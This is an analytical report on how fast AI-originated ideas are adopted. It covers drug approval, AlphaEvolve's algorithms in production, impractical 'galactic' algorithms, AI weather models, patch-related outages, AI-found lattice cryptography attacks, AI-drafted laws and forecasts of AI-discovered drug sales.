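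The osteoporosis drug would miss the deadline by more than four years. If it were so effective that one year of follow-up was enough, approval could come in mid-2034. Even if AI also designed the molecule instantly, the date would move only to late 2033. These dates assume that the drug succeeds, and most drugs fail during development.

### After approval

Doctors can prescribe a drug soon after its approval, but many patients won't get it until an insurer or health service agrees to pay. American insurers may require patients to try a cheaper drug first. In England, the health service normally waits for a recommendation from NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost, and then has three months to fund the drug. Approval in one country may also do little for patients elsewhere. Of the 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025, 30 were available only in China, according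 to the IQVIA Institute.

Doctors then have to decide to prescribe the new drug. They may do so quickly when a fatal disease has no other treatment, but adoption can take years where good alternatives exist, as the slow sales of the psoriasis pill deucravacitinib show. Shortcuts before approval can also delay adoption. An insurer may hesitate to pay for an expensive drug that has improved a marker in one small trial, and a doctor may wait to see whether patients live longer or break fewer bones.

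## Algorithms, chip designs and weather models in everyday use

The clearest examples of AI-originated ideas in everyday use are better ways for companies to run their own computers. A company can adopt these without testing them on patients, getting a regulator's approval or finding an insurer to pay for them. Several came from AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error.

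### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple program that already solves it and an automated evaluator. The system picks some of its better programs and has a language model change parts of their code, a step that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to mutation. The evaluator then runs and scores the new versions. Only the top-ranked programs that give correct results go back into the pool for the next round, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The selection also keeps some variety in the pool, because a program that scores slightly worse but works differently may lead to a better one later.

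FM Logistic, which runs warehouses in more than 14 countries, used AlphaEvolve at a Polish site with over 17,700 storage locations. Workers there drive electric trucks from shelf to shelf collecting cartons. The company's existing program built each route by choosing whichever next step looked best at that moment. In *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (2026), Klimowicz and Nawalgaria describe the evaluator, which scored each program on the average distance driven per item across 60 sample tours. It deducted points if a program overloaded a truck, missed an order, assigned a box twice, let newer orders jump ahead of older ones or took too long to run.

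AlphaEvolve tested hundreds of candidates in each experiment and produced a program that starts each route from a dense cluster of items. If the program can't fill a truck efficiently from there, it puts the orders back for a better route. The new routes are 10.4% more efficient, and the program now runs in production. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria say it saves more than 15,000 kilometers a year at full scale, which seems to be a projection from the test rather than a measured total. The 60 tours in the test cover little more than an hour of work, so the gain could be smaller in a busy season.

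Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and FM Logistic was using its new program by late March 2026, so the project probably took less than a year. Much of the time in such projects goes into deciding what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months refining their goals and finding hidden constraints before it produced valid solutions.

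### Algorithms already in use

| Where | What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | In use or accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers | The rule that assigns jobs to machines | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Spring 2024 |
| Google's AI chips | An arithmetic circuit | Fewer unnecessary bits | May 2025, for a future chip |
| Training of Google's Gemini models | How one step divides up large calculations | Step 23% faster, training 1% shorter | May 2025 |
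| FM Logistic's warehouse | Routes for collecting orders | 10.4% | March 2026 |
| Google's Spanner database | When to merge stored data | 20% less excess writing | May 2026 |

The data-center rule helps a program called Borg decide which machine should run each job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so matching jobs to machines better leaves less capacity unused. A gain of 0.7% is equivalent to adding seven machines for every thousand. Google had been using the rule for more than a year when it published *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

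The 1% reduction in Gemini's training time is another example of Amdahl's law. Making one step 23% faster shortens the whole process by only 1% if that step takes about a twentieth of the total time.

A database like Spanner writes more data than its users store, because it regularly merges old files into new ones. If storing one gigabyte used to require writing ten, a 20% reduction would cut that to eight. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells. They also measure how long it took to find an idea, and Google has published much less about how long its engineers then took to check and install one.

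Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaDev looked for faster ways to sort short lists, a job that programs do constantly. *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线* (钟, 2026), a report in the Chinese trade press, describes it as a forerunner of AlphaEvolve. By the time Google DeepMind announced the results in 2023, AlphaDev's routines were already in a standard library for the C++ programming language. They sorted some very short lists up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 items only about 1.7% faster. Programmers who used the library got the new routines with an ordinary update and didn't have to know that AI had found them.

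### Why companies could adopt these ideas quickly

In each of these cases, a computer could score a new version in minutes or hours, so AlphaEvolve could try thousands. A single organization also had the authority to adopt the result. Google owns its data centers and database, and FM Logistic runs its warehouse. For AlphaDev, the maintainers of the C++ library could accept the new code for everyone who used it.

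Most of the changes were also easy to undo. If the new routes had caused congestion in the warehouse, FM Logistic could have gone back to its old program the same day. AlphaEvolve's solutions are ordinary code, which engineers can read and correct. By contrast, a patient can't undo a dose of a drug, and a factory that has scrapped its steam engine can't easily get it back.

A circuit can't be changed after the chip is manufactured, so Google's engineers had to verify beforehand that the new circuit did the same job as the old one. They could do this because the correct output of an arithmetic circuit is known exactly. The new circuit could also only be used in the next generation of chips, so even a perfect design can take years to reach a data center.

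People still make the final decision. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes customers including Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. He says that the company's engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

### How many proposals companies accept

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius give examples from 16 companies and research institutions that have used AlphaEvolve, but their projects are at very different stages. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The chipmaker Infineon had only run "initial experiments", and the software company Kinaxis had tested its improvements on benchmark data. The list leaves out customers who tried AlphaEvolve and gave up, so it can't be used to calculate an adoption rate.

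There seems to be no published figure for how many of AlphaEvolve's proposals engineers accepted. Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Even if the company had kept ten of them, it would have rejected more than 99.8%. The rejection rate is a poor measure of AlphaEvolve's value, since a rejected program uses only some computing time. The share of projects that ended with new code in production would be more useful.

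Google DeepMind's test of AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems provides the closest thing to a success rate. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. The company set up most of these experiments within hours. The results are informative because they include the failures. The rate for business problems could be lower, because solutions also have to work in places like a busy warehouse, or higher, because fewer people have already tried to solve them.

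### Faster algorithms that nobody can use yet

Some of AI's most celebrated algorithms have no practical use so far. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, runs in every mobile phone and MRI scanner. For a signal of n samples it takes about n log n steps, and since the 1960s nobody had reduced that by more than a constant factor. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps are enough, where ε is 10⁻¹³. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the result amazing but "of absolutely no practical value, for now".

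For a million samples, log n is about 20, and 20 raised to the power of 10⁻¹³ is barely above 1. If each step took as long as before, a computer that did nothing but Fourier transforms for a year would finish about ten microseconds early.

Cook wondered whether this small advance would lead to a larger one, and it did within seven weeks. On November 24, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) steps are enough for a Fourier transform of n samples and that no method can do much better, at least in the standard theoretical model. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that this would cut the number of steps for a million samples by at most a factor of four to five. Even that would be very welcome in a hospital scanner, but Maier expects scanners and software libraries to keep using the old method.

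The theory counts steps but ignores how much work each step takes. Suppose the new method needs ten times as much work per step as the old one. It would then be faster only when 10√(log n) is less than log n. That requires log n to be above 100, which means a signal with more than 10³⁰ samples, too many for any machine to store. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic", and vitalik.eth (2026) judges in *What AI math is like* that most of AI's recent algorithmic discoveries are galactic. Some of the cryptography findings may matter sooner.

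Real programs also spend much of their time moving data between a computer's memory and its processor, which the theoretical model ignores. A method with fewer steps can be slower if it has to fetch data from all over the memory. Matrices, or tables of numbers, are central to AI models, and AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. But its speedup of Gemini's training came from dividing large matrices into more manageable pieces.

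The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October shows an even sharper contrast between theory and use. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some combination of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that the number of steps grows exponentially even with the best method, but OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm for which it grows more slowly. Anthropic's model found the core of its version on October 16 with no human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Others posted simpler proofs within days of the announcements.

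Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the running time of OpenAI's method as 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n), with the exponent multiplied by an unknown constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, a problem with a million variables would take about 2 to the power of 967,000 steps instead of 2 to the power of 1,000,000, and both are far too many for any computer. The method would not halve the exponent until a problem had 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits.

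Engineers already solve many large problems of this type, for example when they check chip designs. Their programs guess some values, work out the consequences and, when they reach a contradiction, record a rule that avoids the same mistake. This method can take exponential time on the worst problems, but practical ones are often much easier. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method.

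The new algorithm also doesn't help with the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of points, which is essentially what FM Logistic's workers face. AlphaEvolve helped them because a warehouse benefits from any route shorter than its current one, even if that route isn't provably the shortest.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results but thinks that people who dwell on this misunderstand mathematical progress. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find unforeseen uses for the new ideas once they understand them. The refutation could also lead to new uses, because it removes the support for many arguments that other problems have no faster algorithm. This gives researchers a reason to look again for faster algorithms, though the problems may still be hard.

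How soon these ideas are put to use depends partly on how quickly anyone can understand them. David Harvey co-authored the 2021 multiplication algorithm that one of OpenAI's results builds on. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he writes that after two weeks of work on the new paper he understood only a small fraction of it, whereas an AI model seemed to understand all of it within minutes. If AI can also find the applications, slow human understanding may not delay them for long. An indirect benefit before the end of 2031 is therefore quite possible, but it would probably come from a different algorithm that borrows one of these ideas.

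### AI weather forecasts

Weather forecasting shows how quickly a cautious public institution can adopt AI. Forecasters have adopted the AI model itself, whereas AlphaEvolve's users adopted ideas that it proposed. The steps were still much the same, since the model had to compare well with an existing method before anyone relied on it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Researchers at ECMWF and elsewhere explore whether AI could forecast the weather |
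| February 2022 | The first AI models compete with physics-based ones |
| Early 2023 | ECMWF begins work on a prototype |
| October 2023 | ECMWF starts publishing experimental forecasts |
| February 2025 | ECMWF's AI model becomes operational |
| December 2025 | The American weather agency, NOAA, puts its own AI models into operation |

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, took about seven years to go from first exploring AI weather models to using them regularly. Regular use began three years after the first competitive models appeared and two years after work on the prototype started. Five years was therefore enough once the method worked, but not when counted from the first studies. Most of these dates come from Chantry (2026), in *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System*.

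Traditional models calculate the weather from the laws of physics, while ECMWF's AI model has learned from records of past weather how conditions usually develop. According to ECMWF (2025), the AI model outperforms the physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. Chantry says a forecast takes the AI model two minutes, compared with an hour for the physics-based model.

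AI weather models were easy to test because researchers can compare a ten-day forecast with the weather ten days later, or try the model on past years that it wasn't trained on. A trial of an osteoporosis drug may need three years to produce one result, while researchers can check a weather model against new observations every day.

ECMWF still runs its physics-based model alongside the AI model, and NOAA does the same with its own models. ECMWF's physics-based model gives finer detail, with grid points 9 kilometers apart, compared with 28 for the AI model. The AI model also depends on the physics-based system for its starting conditions, which combine a previous short-term forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, ships and ground stations. Running both models costs more, but it let ECMWF adopt the AI model without trusting it completely.

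The first version of ECMWF's AI weather model produced a single forecast at a time. On July 1, 2025, ECMWF added a set of slightly varied forecasts, and the differences among them show how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF also trained the people who use the results, and its webinars in November 2025 drew forecasters from more than 100 countries.

### The rush to patch software

Companies sometimes have to act on an AI's findings faster than they would like. When AI finds a security flaw in a widely used program, attackers may find the same flaw, so delaying a fix is dangerous. But a patch changes a working system, and a hurried one can break something else.

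In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

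The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the patching of flaws found by AI, but officials didn't blame such patching for any of the other outages. Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage, which it attributed partly to a failure during a server upgrade. The evidence therefore supports a connection at the NSA, but not the popular theory that AI caused all the outages. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds it more frightening that nobody attacked these systems.

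More patches could cause more outages even if engineers are as careful as before. Suppose each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage. A company that installs 20 patches a month has an 18% chance of at least one outage in that time. If AI finds five times as many flaws and the company installs 100 patches a month, the chance rises to 63%. The New York Times' *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026) also predicts that the problem will get worse, and mentions a security researcher who compares modern software to a house of cards.

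A company can lower the risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and watching them for a day or two before updating the rest, but attackers can break into the unpatched machines in the meantime.

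## How governments act on AI findings and policy proposals

A company can often install a software patch within days. Changing the methods that protect banks, phones and government records takes much longer, because officials have to decide what to recommend and thousands of organizations have to act on it. AI has recently produced findings that call for this kind of official response, as well as proposals for laws and rules.

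### What AI found about lattice cryptography

Much of today's encryption relies on problems such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors, which a large quantum computer could do quickly. Nobody has built a large enough one yet, but governments and companies have begun switching to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

Many of these problems involve lattices, regular grids of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions without a secret description of the grid. Two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) depend on this difficulty. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program. Both use structured lattices, in which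 a short pattern generates most of the numbers. The pattern keeps keys small, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that does exploit it, found by an internal Claude model. A panel of cryptographers explains the result in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack takes roughly 2^(k(log₂ n)²) steps, where n is the size of each block in the pattern and k depends on the number of blocks. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² from 64 to 81, or 27%, but roughly doubles the exponent for the best earlier attacks. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

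The new attack doesn't threaten the standards as people use them. Their stronger versions add more blocks but keep the block size, n, at 256. At that size, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical. The panel estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Like many of AI's other recent algorithms, the attack is "galactic", meaning that it outperforms older methods only on problems too large to arise in practice.

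The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether the improvements will matter at the sizes in use. The panel recommends continuing the switch from the older systems, because a much smaller quantum computer could break them. It also advises choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

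### Days to assess, years to replace

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | Anthropic shares its results with outside cryptographers |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic publishes, and the panel releases its assessment |
| December 3, 2026 | NIST says it remains confident in its standards |
| December 31, 2030 | Deadline for the most important federal systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys |
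| December 31, 2031 | Deadline for the same systems to use post-quantum signatures |

The panel needed two weeks. NIST (2026) responded three days after publication. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave the US government its results in advance, though, so NIST may have had longer to prepare.

The assessment was quick partly because a computer had already checked the proofs in Lean, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The panel could concentrate on estimating how much computation the attack would need against real systems, and it used AI models to help. The conclusion was also convenient, since nobody had to change a standard. If the panel had found ML-KEM broken, governments would have needed a replacement, and NIST took almost eight years to produce its first post-quantum standards, from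 inviting candidates in 2016 to publication in 2024.

Flaws are much easier to deal with before a method becomes a standard. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had broken two test keys for HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering. Breaking them took a few hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). No deployed system was affected, so none had to be replaced.

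The two deadlines in the table come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 22. They apply to systems whose failure or exposure would do serious damage, but not to national security systems, which have their own rules. The order also directs officials to propose a rule requiring certain federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Matishak and Martin write that agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole migration, although that date doesn't appear in the order.

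Replacing cryptography takes years because it's built into so many programs and devices. An agency has to find every one that uses the old methods, including equipment whose software it can't update. Two computers can use a new method only if both support it. Federal agencies also need products that have passed NIST's validation program, and a NIST official told CyberScoop that NIST would be further ahead with its queue if it hadn't lost staff.

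### The weaknesses that officials haven't described

Besides the lattice results, which concern the new standards, a separate set of AI discoveries about older methods still in use led US officials to urge a faster switch. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

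Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

The official response therefore seems to have come within months of the discovery. Earlier work made this speed possible, as it did with the COVID-19 vaccines. The government had decided on the migration long before, and NIST had already published the replacements. AI's findings changed the urgency of a policy whose content people had already settled.

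Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to migrate their systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Part of the usual delay is evidently a matter of priorities. But two wealthy software companies that control most of their systems can do this much more easily than a hospital network or a tax agency.

Secrecy makes it harder for others to set priorities. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several cryptographic methods but doesn't say that anyone has broken them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that people are panicking because they lack solid information, which is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. The government has a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them now would help attackers. It could still brief independent cryptographers and let them advise the public, as Soghoian recommends.

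Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the AI companies halt their cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. Soghoian considers such a ban unwise and unlikely to work. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argue that early discovery gives defenders time and that adversaries will find the same weaknesses anyway. The reported halt suggests that a government can stop research quickly, even though it needs years to replace the cryptography that the research has undermined.

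### Laws and rules drafted with AI

When a government uses AI to make policy, the AI may draft a rule that officials already want, choose among options they have listed, or come up with the rule itself. Only in the last case does the rule count as AI-originated.

The best-known AI-written bill to become law comes from Porto Alegre in southern Brazil. City councilor Ramiro Rosário wanted to stop the water department from charging people to replace stolen water meters. He gave ChatGPT a 289-character prompt and got back a bill with eight articles and a justification, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). The council approved the bill unanimously in October 2023, and the mayor signed it on November 23 as Porto Alegre City Council's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023).

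Staff at the Porto Alegre City Council heavily revised ChatGPT's draft of the ordinance, although Fox News reported that ChatGPT had written it entirely. The council's side-by-side comparison shows that they turned the opening articles into a single addition to a 1987 law and changed "property owner" to "user of the service", which would cover tenants too. The final text lets the department charge for a new meter if it can prove that the user was negligent.

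ChatGPT came up with one provision itself, suggesting that owners shouldn't have to pay their water bills until the department replaced the meter. Rosário told a Brazilian news site that he kept the idea because it was good, "even though it wasn't mine". The final bill has a related clause that applies if the department misses a deadline for replacing the meter. AI only assisted with the ordinance as a whole, but the case shows that a small provision suggested by AI can become law within months. There seems to be no published evaluation of the ordinance's effects.

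Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only after the mayor had signed the proposal into law. He told the Associated Press that it would never have reached a vote if he had revealed this earlier. The council's president called it a "dangerous precedent" but conceded that no law forbade it. The proposal therefore passed quickly partly because other councilors didn't know about ChatGPT's role, and other legislatures may start to ask whether AI helped write the proposals before them.

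On April 14, 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones, with a new Regulatory Intelligence Office in charge, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The system is supposed to link legislation with court judgments and government services, track how laws affect people, and suggest changes. If it works as described, it could come up with policies as well as draft them. A month later, the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet said in *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) that people would still approve and issue every regulation.

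The system was still in development in November 2026, nineteen months after it was announced. The cabinet's secretary general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that month that the government hoped to make it available to federal and local bodies in 2027 (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026). The government wants the system to shorten the process of issuing a law by up to 70%, though nobody has yet measured a saving. A 70% cut would reduce a ten-month process to three months, but the law's effects on people would still take as long to appear once it was issued.

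ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with AI and had already used it to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes the department's top lawyer as saying that the department doesn't need a perfect rule, only one that is "good enough". The plan is meant to speed up drafting, and the reports don't suggest that AI would decide what the rules should achieve.

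AI has also helped officials look for rules to abolish. The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (2025) described a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group that President Trump created. The group hoped to eliminate about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal rules. In less than two weeks, the tool had helped housing department staff decide what to propose for 1,083 sections of regulation, although an employee said it had misread the law in several places. The department would still have to go through a legal process to repeal the rules.

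### Rules that AI designed in experiments

Researchers have gone further in simulations and games, where AI can test many versions of a rule. The best-known attempt at economic policy is Salesforce's *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). It simulates a small world in which workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn money. The workers learn how to do best for themselves under the current taxes, while an AI planner adjusts the tax rate for each income bracket to get the best combination of equality and total income.

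In an earlier version of the study, from 2020, the planner's taxes improved this combination by 16% over a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When people played a simplified version of the game, the planner's taxes did about as well as Saez's formula on the same measure. That is a good result for tax rates from a simulation, but it gives little reason to expect the 16% gain in a real economy, where people can also move abroad, hire accountants to lower their taxes or vote out the government.

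In the Google DeepMind study *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let players decide what counted as a good rule for dividing a shared pot of coins. They put people in groups of four and gave some of them more coins than others. In each of ten rounds, the players chose how much to put into the pot, which grew by 60% and was then divided among them according to a rule. After playing under two different rules, they voted for the one they preferred.

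The researchers trained an AI to design a rule that would win these votes, using simulated players that imitated human ones. Its rule beat three standard rules, which divided the pot equally, in proportion to each player's contribution, or in proportion to the share of their coins each player put in. The AI's rule mostly rewarded people for giving a large share of what they had, so a poorer player could earn a good return on a small sum. It gave very little to a rich player who contributed only a small share.

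The AI came up with that rule itself, which is closer to originating a policy than drafting an ordinance is. But the players could test both rules in one session with only coins at stake, while voters can't try two tax systems before choosing one. A rule that wins a majority could also treat a minority badly. Koster and colleagues caution that their work isn't an argument for AI government.

The Habermas Machine, also from Google DeepMind, helps groups find statements they can agree on. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about rational public debate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked small groups of British people to write their opinions on divisive questions. A language model wrote possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. Participants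 criticized the top statement, and the system revised it.

In experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to become less divided. But a statement that everyone accepts can still rest on a factual mistake, and the system doesn't check whether the policy it describes would work. It's best seen as a way to speed up consultation.

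None of these three studies reports that a government adopted its results, and there seems to be no well-known case since. The AI Economist's code has been public since 2020, so access to the idea isn't the obstacle to adoption.

### What slows policy down

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, give the public a month or two to comment, and respond to the important objections before they publish a final version. Repealing a rule usually takes the same steps. AI can write the proposal in minutes and sort the comments, but the public still needs time to read and respond. If people use AI to write longer and more detailed comments, the agency may have more to answer.

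Once an agency issues a rule, opponents can sue, and courts can strike the rule down if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its choice. A hasty draft could therefore lose more time in court than it saved. Laws also have to pass votes, and many divide people over values or over who pays, disagreements that better drafting doesn't settle.

People also need reasons to accept a rule, especially one that burdens them. Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that issues business licenses. Applicants should be treated fairly, know who is responsible and be able to challenge a wrong or biased decision. The same applies to laws that AI proposes. For example, ministers will find it hard to defend tax rates they can't explain.

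Finding out whether a policy worked can take longer than passing it. Suppose a legislature adopts an AI-designed income tax in mid-2027, and it takes effect in January 2028. Taxpayers file their first returns under it in spring 2029, and detailed statistics might come out in 2030. The first year's data could be misleading, since some people will have moved income into 2027 to avoid the new rates. A reliable evaluation would need at least a second year of data, so it wouldn't be ready until about the end of 2031. The effects on careers, saving and where people live would take longer to measure.

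### What governments can do within months

Governments can act much faster when one person has the authority to decide. Trump's June order gave the White House budget office 90 days to tell agencies how to carry out the migration, and the office did so in two, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. Emergency powers can work just as quickly. A proposal from an AI that appealed to a president or prime minister could therefore become official policy within weeks.

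But an order often only starts the slower work of carrying it out. The agencies have until 2030 and 2031 to replace the cryptography, and the order makes that work subject to available funding. The requirement for contractors still has to go through the usual rulemaking process. A later president can also revoke an executive order more easily than Congress can repeal a law, so organizations may hesitate to spend years on an order that could soon be revoked.

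Pilots avoid some of these problems because they affect fewer people and are easier to undo. The UAE has a "regulations laboratory" that lets companies test new technology that existing law would block or doesn't cover. Al Hammadi said that driverless vehicles are already in commercial service after such tests, while the cabinet decision to regulate them is still being prepared.

The most promising pilots for AI's own ideas are those whose results officials can measure quickly. Google's Green Light project, for example, uses AI to recommend new timings for traffic signals. City engineers review the recommendations, can install them within minutes, and can compare traffic before and after within weeks. Changes to bus schedules, inspection routes and the wording of official letters are also quick to make and measure, and they usually don't require a vote.

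However, these are improvements to how a government runs its services, and most people wouldn't call them policies. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have both enacted and evaluated a substantial AI-originated policy, such as a new tax, benefit or regulation. A pilot could produce one before the end of 2031 if its effects show up within a year or two. A national reform would probably have to start by 2028 to leave time for even a preliminary evaluation by then.

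## What experts and forecasters expect by the early 2030s

Most forecasts about AI concern what it will be able to do, and few cover when people will use its ideas. One exception is a question about drug sales that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,022 members of the public answered it.

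### Sales of AI-discovered drugs

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts of the percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs that will come from AI-discovered drugs or products derived from them. The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2030, the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 2.2% to 10%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers for 2027 and 2030, but for 2040 the superforecasters expected 45% and the public 15%.

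In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues count a drug as recently approved only in the year of its approval and the year after. If the FDA approves the psoriasis pill zasocitinib in March 2027, it could count toward the 2027 figure but not the 2030 one, even if many more patients are taking it by then.

Reaching the forecast 5% in 2030 would be harder than it looks. According to IntuitionLabs, a 2024 analysis found that AI had discovered only 67 of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, or about 1%. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so if AI discovered 1% of those approved in 2029 and 2030, that would be one drug. To reach 5% of sales, it would have to sell about five times as much as the average of the others. Some panelists thought a blockbuster could sell that much. But new drugs typically earn only 20% of their eventual peak in their first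 year, so one approved late in 2030 would contribute very little.

Two experts who agreed about the science could have given very different answers, depending on what they counted as an AI-discovered drug. FRI plans to check whether a company's reports mention at least one significant use of AI in discovering the drug. Many AI-assisted drugs could meet that test, which would make 5% easier to reach. But Murphy and colleagues also describe the question as covering AI methods "available after 2022". If that excludes older methods, zasocitinib and rentosertib wouldn't count, and hardly any drug could qualify by 2030. One panelist wrote that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase 3, and FRI noted that this was true at the time, although zasocitinib was already in Phase 3.

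Most of the panel's other forecasts about use concern AI products. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27%. Experts also expected 25 to 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to involve AI by 2030, up from about 3% in 2022, but a paper can involve AI without containing any ideas from it.

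Drug executives have made a much higher forecast, reported in BioPharma Boardroom's *CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development*, that by 2030 companies will have used AI to discover or develop 52% of newly approved drugs. "Develop" could include using AI to recruit patients or run a factory, so the forecast could come true even if AI discovered none of the drugs. A more recent industry survey, reported in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), suggests that the number of new drug programs could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. Few drugs from those extra programs could reach patients before 2032.

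### Bets on the first approval

In July 2025, bets on *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, implied a 79% chance that the FDA would approve at least one such drug by the end of 2030, with 47% for one to five and 32% for more than five. Only seven people had traded. They also gave a 5% chance to more than 100 approvals, which is about as many new drugs of all kinds as the FDA approves in two years.

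A drug counts only if AI helped generate its molecular structure and the company or a published paper says so. Using AI only to choose the target or to optimize the drug afterward isn't enough, and new uses for old drugs don't count. Rentosertib fits this rule best, but its maker doesn't expect any approval before September 2030, and all the patients in its large trial are in China. It is debatable whether zasocitinib and the asthma antibody GB-0895 count. A 79% chance seems reasonable if zasocitinib counts and too high if it doesn't. The bets were placed before zasocitinib's successful Phase 3 results, so traders might give higher odds today.

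Other odds on the site are hard to believe. In December 2025, Manifold's *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure* put the chance of approval before 2030 at 55%. To count, a treatment must completely cure a previously incurable illness that affects at least a million people, and it must work in more than half of cases. That is far harder than getting an AI drug approved, and no drug described in the clinical record so far comes close.

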